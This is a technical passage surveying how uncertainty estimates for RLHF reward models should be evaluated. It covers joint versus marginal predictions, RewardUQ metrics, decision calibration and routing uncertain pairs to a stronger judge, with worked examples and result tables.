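Even without selection or drift, a correct prediction for each case can omit information needed for a decision. A marginal prediction gives the probabilities for one outcome, while a joint prediction gives them for several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Under the second, the coin either always lands heads (with probability 2/3) or always lands tails (1/3). Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the probability of five tails in a row is 0.4% under the first belief and 33% under the second.

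*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a choice between two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The chance of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for both. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Over ten tosses, this gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin alone.

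In comparisons between responses, the fair coin corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and the unknown coin to epistemic uncertainty. A calibrated probability of 0.5 is correct for both. This is one way an ensemble can be as well calibrated as Gleave and Irving's and still be a poor guide to which labels to buy.

How much a decision can lose from this is the subject of a theorem by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. It states that some decision problems exist in which optimal marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random guessing. The proof uses τ labels that are all +1 or all −1, each with probability 1/2. An action a assigns +1 or −1 to each label, and its reward is

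1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ)/τ)².

With two labels, the action (+1, −1) always earns 1, because its two terms cancel whether the labels are both +1 or both −1. The action (+1, +1) always earns 0. Someone who multiplies the marginal predictions treats the labels as independent and so calculates an expected reward of 0.5 for every action. They then choose at random and earn 0.5 on average. The theorem shows what can happen in a specially constructed problem, and the loss in this one shrinks as labels are added. With τ labels, random guessing earns 1 − 1/τ on average, which is 0.9 for ten labels.

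Wen and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost by acting on an imperfect joint prediction. If the prediction's expected KL divergence from the ideal prediction is ε, the loss is at most √(2ε), so an ε of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. The bound holds for every decision whose reward depends on the predicted labels and lies between 0 and 1.

*The Neural Testbed* measures how often methods do well on one of the two kinds of accuracy but not the other. In its problems, randomly generated neural networks assign one of two labels to each point in a plane. Osband and colleagues tuned seven methods and tested their predictions for single labels and for ten labels at once. The table shows five of the methods; lower is better in the last three columns.

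| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A prior function is a fixed random network added to each ensemble member, which keeps the members' predictions different where data are scarce. Adding prior functions reduced the joint loss by a quarter, although the resulting ensemble had the highest calibration error of all seven methods. The ordinary ensemble, without prior functions, was hardly better than a single network at joint prediction.

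The team then used the methods for Thompson sampling among 1,000 actions, leaving out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. Total loss of reward over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint loss from the testbed but not significantly with the marginal loss. This is good evidence that marginal tests can miss what matters for sequential choices, though the problems are artificial and prior functions helped mainly where training data were scarce. A reward model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of comparisons may have plenty of data on common kinds of response but almost none on the kinds that optimization produces.

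Testing a reward model's joint predictions would require care in choosing inputs and collecting labels. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022), randomly drawn inputs failed to expose bad joint predictions once inputs had many dimensions. Such inputs are mostly unrelated, so their labels are nearly independent and multiplying the marginal predictions is nearly right. In a simple statistical model with five or more dimensions, even 10,000 inputs at a time did not clearly separate the ideal predictor from one that always answered 0.5. Drawing two inputs at random and repeating them to make a set of ten solved the problem. Repeats of a photograph can reuse one label, because identical images almost always get the same label. Repeats of a preference comparison would need fresh labels from different annotators, because reusing one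 label would make people seem to agree on a pair that divides them.

### Comparing and querying several responses

Choosing between two responses depends on the error in the difference between their scores. If the errors have standard deviations u₁ and u₂ and correlation ρ, the difference has variance

u₁² + u₂² − 2ρu₁u₂.

Suppose one response scores 2.0 and another 1.5, each with u = 1, so their 95% intervals overlap almost completely. If their errors are normal and independent, and nothing else is known about their quality, the first response is better with probability 64%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, perhaps because both responses share a style that the reward model overrates, the probability is 94%. Each response's interval is the same in both cases, so correct coverage does not help distinguish them. AdvPO accounts for these correlations, whereas a penalty on each response's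 own u ignores them.

Choosing several comparisons to label raises the same issue. In the labelling test, a pair to which half the ensemble gave a probability of 0.1 and half gave 0.9 had an information gain of 0.53 bits. If the ensemble splits the same way on two such pairs, their labels together provide 0.74 bits, so the second adds only 0.21. If the splits are unrelated, the two labels provide 1.06 bits. A rule that ranks comparisons one at a time gives these pairs the same priority in both cases. Melo and colleagues' diversity term is a substitute for computing the joint gain.

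Each member of an ensemble scores every response, so a developer can compute the spread of r(x,y) − r(x,y′) across members directly. This is no longer possible if the developer keeps only a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Neither the standard deviations nor the spread of the differences reveals errors that all members share.

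## Which criterion to use for which purpose

How a developer should choose between uncertainty estimates depends largely on what the estimate is for. The developer can compare candidates on labelled comparisons or by the results of using them. Researchers disagree about which is the better guide, and both sides have good arguments.

### The case for intrinsic tests

*RewardUQ* is the most systematic intrinsic comparison for reward models. The ETH team tested four designs: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight lightly fine-tuned copies of one model, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian last layer. They trained these on three preference datasets and evaluated them on RewardBench, a public collection of response pairs in which the better response is known.

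Their metrics count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses, each r ± βu, do not overlap. Let w be the accuracy, CT the share of all comparisons with a confident and correct prediction, and CF the share with a confident but wrong one. The ranking score is

RS = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw).

With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is CT − CF. The team chose α = 0.2. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.40/0.84 − 0.02/0.36 = 0.42.

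A second metric checks the intervals against observed frequencies. The ends of the intervals give a lower bound on the preference probability, σ((r − βu) − (r′ + βu′)). The metric groups comparisons into bins by this bound and averages the amounts by which the bound exceeds the observed frequency. Upper bounds give the same result, because each corresponds to a lower bound for the reversed pair.

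The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the design. Designs that keep the language model frozen did much better when built on an existing reward model than on a general-purpose model. Bound errors were mostly below 0.04 for every design.

*RewardUQ* leaves out policy training because it adds confounding variables. A study that tests one design in one training loop can easily mistake an effect of the starting model for an effect of the uncertainty method. Experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *RewardUQ*, illustrate the problem. With the same ensemble design, DPO did worse under one selection rule than with random pairs, and much better under another. The largest DPO gain, 0.137, came from always pairing the answers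 of a large and a small Qwen model and assuming that the large model's answer was better, which requires no uncertainty estimate and no labels. But the same pairs improved a reward model by only 0.100, far less than random pairs did.

The *RewardUQ* metrics also have weaknesses. A reward model with 90% accuracy and u = 0 everywhere counts as confident in every prediction, so it scores 0.90/0.92 − 0.10/0.28 = 0.62. This beats the 0.42 of the less accurate model whose u was informative. Zero-width intervals can also pass the bound test, since the lower bound is then the predicted probability itself, which may be well calibrated. The score also depends on β, which *RewardUQ* sets to 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian last layer. A different β would change which predictions count as confident, although a tuned penalty weight would cancel the difference.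 *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score may not capture everything that matters downstream.

Intrinsic metrics can also disagree. Pan and colleagues tested each method on the half of UltraFeedback responses to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty. MCNF explained 77% of the variance in ratings, compared with 66% for deep evidential regression, but its mean squared error was higher (0.503 against 0.403). This can happen because the ratings vary more in some halves than in others.

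### Recalibration that improved decisions

The strongest evidence that calibration matters comes from experiments that change it and measure the result. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. The method sets aside part of the agent's experience and uses it to fit a function that maps predicted cumulative probabilities to observed frequencies. If outcomes fall below the predicted 90% point only 75% of the time, the function maps 0.9 to 0.75. The agent then plans with the corrected probabilities and refits the function as new experience arrives.

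In one experiment, the agent ordered perishable stock for a supermarket chain and was penalized for each spoiled unit and each unit of unmet demand. Recalibration reduced the total penalty from 20,506 to 16,793 units, or 18% (the paper's text gives 14%). The recalibrated agent wasted more than twice as much food but ran out of stock far less often. On the simulated running task HalfCheetah, recalibration halved the experience needed to reach near-optimal performance.

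A third experiment used an algorithm that repeatedly picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Recalibration made no difference on synthetic data that fitted the algorithm's linear model. It clearly helped on three of four real datasets, where the linear model was probably wrong. On one of them, total reward rose from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200.

These results show that miscalibration can be harmful, and reward models are also likely to violate the assumptions behind their uncertainty estimates. But Malik's agents observe the outcome of each action, such as the next day's demand or the robot's next position, so every round supplies calibration data from the current policy without extra labeling. The developer of a language model has to pay for labels after each change of policy.

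It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better uncertainty estimates. The recalibration function can shift the centre of a forecast as well as its width. Malik and colleagues found that the uncorrected algorithm systematically underrated the best action and overrated the one it chose, so some of the improvement may come from better average predictions. They also acknowledge that uncalibrated forecasts can work well if they rank the actions correctly. Recalibrating u should therefore help less when a developer has already tuned λ.

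Bayesian optimization uses a probabilistic model to decide where to evaluate an expensive function next, and evidence on whether better calibration helps it is mixed. In *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023), recalibrating the model during the search led to lower minima on average over five runs. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compared several kinds of model and found no significant correlation between calibration error and regret, the shortfall from the best possible value. These findings can both be true because the first experiment changed the calibration of a given model, while the models in the second also differed in other ways. The second also measured calibration on randomly drawn points, which may differ from the points a search visits.

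### The case for downstream tests

Held-out comparisons have the same limitation for reward models. Xu and colleagues trained a model that takes two responses and predicts which is better. It was right on 79.3% of held-out pairs from its own dataset, but on 44.9% of the hard pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark in which style can mislead a judge about content. That is below the 50% expected from guessing. Optimization tends to find such weaknesses, so a downstream test checks u on the responses where u matters, even if nobody knew of the weakness beforehand.

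A downstream test also measures what users care about. Someone who reads the best of 16 answers benefits if the penalty selects a better answer, whether or not the intervals behind it had the right width. The outcome can also often be measured when coverage can't. Xu and colleagues argue that the arbitrary constant for each prompt leaves the uncertainty of a single response's reward ill-defined, but people can still say which of two finished responses they prefer.

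The strongest objection to downstream tests is that a good result may have nothing to do with u. Controls such as the plain mean and a shuffled u can test for this. A developer who plans to keep the same reward model, prompts and amount of optimization may not need to know the cause, since the test covers the planned use. The cause matters when any of these changes, because a gain from averaging or shorter responses may not carry over in the same way as a gain from recognizing errors.

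Researchers can run intrinsic tests on optimized responses, which would address the strongest objection to these tests, that their data leave out the responses optimization produces. With a gold model, the labels cost almost nothing. Without one, people can compare the winner of best-of-n with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and the developer can check how often the predicted preference is right at each level of uncertainty. Such a test could show that u fails on the winners even if the procedure as a whole improves results. As with any calibration on selected responses, the labels hold for only one policy and one selection rule.

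### Calibration for a stated set of decisions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed decision calibration, a criterion that combines features of both kinds of test. It requires predictions to be right on average for a stated set of decisions, and allows errors that could not be detected through those decisions.

Let p(X) be the predicted probabilities for case X and p*(X) the true ones. A loss ℓ gives the cost of each action under each outcome, and a rule δ turns predictions into actions. For a set L of losses, decision calibration requires

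E_X E_{Ŷ∼p(X)}[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p(X)))] = E_X E_{Y∼p*(X)}[ℓ(Y, δ(p(X)))]

for every loss in L and every rule that would be optimal for some loss in L if the predictions were correct. The left side is the cost that the decision maker expects, and the right side is the actual average cost.

If the expected loss under the predictions matches the actual loss for every decision rule in a set, the decision maker can reliably forecast the loss from each rule. The rule with the lowest expected loss then also has the lowest actual loss, so trusting the predictions is at least as good as following any other rule in the set.

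Suppose a reward model predicts which of two responses is better, and the developer can accept its verdict or ask a stronger judge. A wrong verdict costs 1 and asking costs 0.2, so the best rule for correct predictions is to ask whenever the favored response has a probability below 0.8. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

| Predicted probability that the favored response is better | Pairs | Actual frequency | Action when asking costs 0.2 |
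|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.70 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 200 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 300 | 0.95 | Accept |
| 0.95 | 300 | 0.85 | Accept |

Every prediction is wrong by 10 or 15 points, but the errors cancel among pairs that receive the same action, so the expected and actual costs are both 0.14 per pair. The expected and actual costs also match for always asking (0.20), which would be optimal if a call cost 0, and for never asking (0.21), which would be optimal if a call cost 0.5. The predictions are therefore decision-calibrated for these three prices, and the developer can safely follow the rule.

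They are not decision-calibrated for a price of 0.1. The threshold is then 0.9, so the developer accepts only the verdicts in the last row, where the reward model is wrong 15% of the time. The expected cost is 0.085, but the actual cost is 0.115. The developer could have got the cost down to 0.085 by accepting the verdicts in the third row instead and asking about the rest. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a way to measure miscalibration by the payoff that a decision maker gives up by trusting the predictions, which is 0.03 per pair here.

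Zhao and colleagues prove that requiring the condition for every price between 0 and 1 amounts to ordinary calibration of the model's confidence in its verdicts. Requiring it for every possible loss is much harder, because each distinct prediction must then be checked separately against the data. If the condition must hold only for losses with at most K actions, the number of labelled cases needed grows only polynomially with K and the number of outcomes. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for the division of predictions among K actions that has the largest average errors, then shifts the predictions for each action to remove those errors.

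They tested it on a classifier that distinguishes seven kinds of skin lesion. When the choice was between treatment and no treatment, the actual loss was generally much greater than the expected loss before recalibration and nearly equal to it afterwards. In a broader test with 500 random loss functions and three actions, recalibration narrowed the gap between expected and actual losses but reduced the losses themselves only slightly. Recalibration therefore mainly helped by making the losses from decisions easier to predict.

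Decision calibration concerns averages, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular decision is good. A classifier that always predicts the overall frequency of each outcome satisfies it perfectly. Best-of-n also doesn't quite fit the definition, because the choice depends on many scores at once, but a similar condition would be useful. Let y_λ be the response selected with penalty weight λ, and r̂ the developer's prediction of gold reward after any correction for uncertainty. The condition is

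E[r̂(x, y_λ)] = E[g(x, y_λ)] for every λ under consideration.

The λ with the highest predicted average would then also have the highest gold reward. Wrong predictions for responses that no λ selects would do no harm. Checking the condition requires labels only on the selected responses.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested using uncertainty to decide when to accept a reward model's verdict and when to ask a stronger judge. Their reward model scores pairs of responses directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant that individual reward scores carry for each prompt. Its uncertainty grows with a pair's distance from the training data, and they send pairs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, the stronger judge. They leave out aleatoric uncertainty because a stronger judge may not help much when neither response is clearly better.

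The comparison method sends the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so both methods make the same number of calls. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench, 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench, 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench, all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
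| RM-Bench, 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench, all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so equal numbers of calls don't take quite the same time. Even so, sending it the most uncertain 24% of RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

On RewardBench's chat questions, the reward model alone was right on 95.8% and the judge alone on 95.5%, but sending the uncertain pairs to the judge raised accuracy to 98.3%. The judge was not more accurate overall, so selecting by u must have picked out pairs on which the judge corrected the reward model. On safety questions, random selection did better than selecting by u at the same setting (91.6% against 90.0%). A stricter control than random selection would send the judge the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, which requires no separate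 uncertainty estimate.

When the team used the combined system to train a language model, the benefit was smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the win rate on the benchmark Arena-Hard was 29.8% when pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random, compared with 28.1% without the judge. Sending 6.4% at random gave 26.5%, which is lower than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9% of the pairs that arose during training, so a developer couldn't have used RewardBench to predict what share of training pairs would go to the judge.

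### Matching the test to the use

The table lists what u has to get right for each use and a test that would show it.

| Use | What u must get right | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with tuned λ | Which responses to a prompt the proxy overrates; a uniform error in scale does no harm | Quality of the selected responses on new prompts, compared with the plain mean and a shuffled u |
| Fixed or transferred λ | The same, and the size of u in the new setting | The same comparison in the new setting with λ fixed in advance, plus a check of u against the size of errors on selected responses |
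| Choosing comparisons to label | Which labels would improve the model most, allowing for overlap between them | Number of labels needed for the intended use, compared with random and diversity-only selection |
| Sending cases to a stronger judge | Where the judge would correct the reward model; with a fixed threshold, also the size of u | Accuracy at equal cost, compared with random selection; for a threshold, also the total cost in the new setting |
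| Stopping a run | When gold reward begins to fall | Gold reward at the stopping point in new runs, compared with a KL threshold from earlier runs |
| Claiming a safety bound | How often the bound holds for the responses that users receive | Coverage on a fresh labelled sample of those responses |

For best-of-n with a tuned λ, a downstream test is enough, and an estimate that passes it shouldn't be rejected for poor coverage. A fixed λ requires both downstream and coverage tests. If the penalty fails in a new setting, the downstream result alone doesn't show whether u has the wrong scale, which a few labels could correct, or is high for the wrong responses.

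For labelling, an intrinsic test can rule out poor uncertainty estimates with little compute before anyone runs an experiment. But the *RewardUQ* metrics score each comparison separately, so they can't reveal whether a batch contains many similar comparisons. The final test must also match how the labels will be used, because pairs that suit a reward model may not suit DPO.

A stopping rule is harder to test because each training run has only one peak in gold reward. Labelling more responses locates that peak more precisely but doesn't show whether the rule works in other runs. If u and a KL threshold were equally good, u would win five out of five independent runs about 3% of the time. Five wins would therefore be reasonable evidence for u, but three would be almost none.

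Coverage is essential only for a safety bound. Higher gold reward cannot replace it, because average quality can improve while rare, severe failures remain. A random sample of 299 responses with no violations gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of responses violate the bound. For a limit of 0.1%, the sample must contain 2,995 responses, also with no violations. The responses must come from the final system, after any best-of-n selection, and people or a program must be able to tell whether each one violates the bound. Checking this is feasible for something like a false medical claim, but much harder for a general reward that no one can observe.
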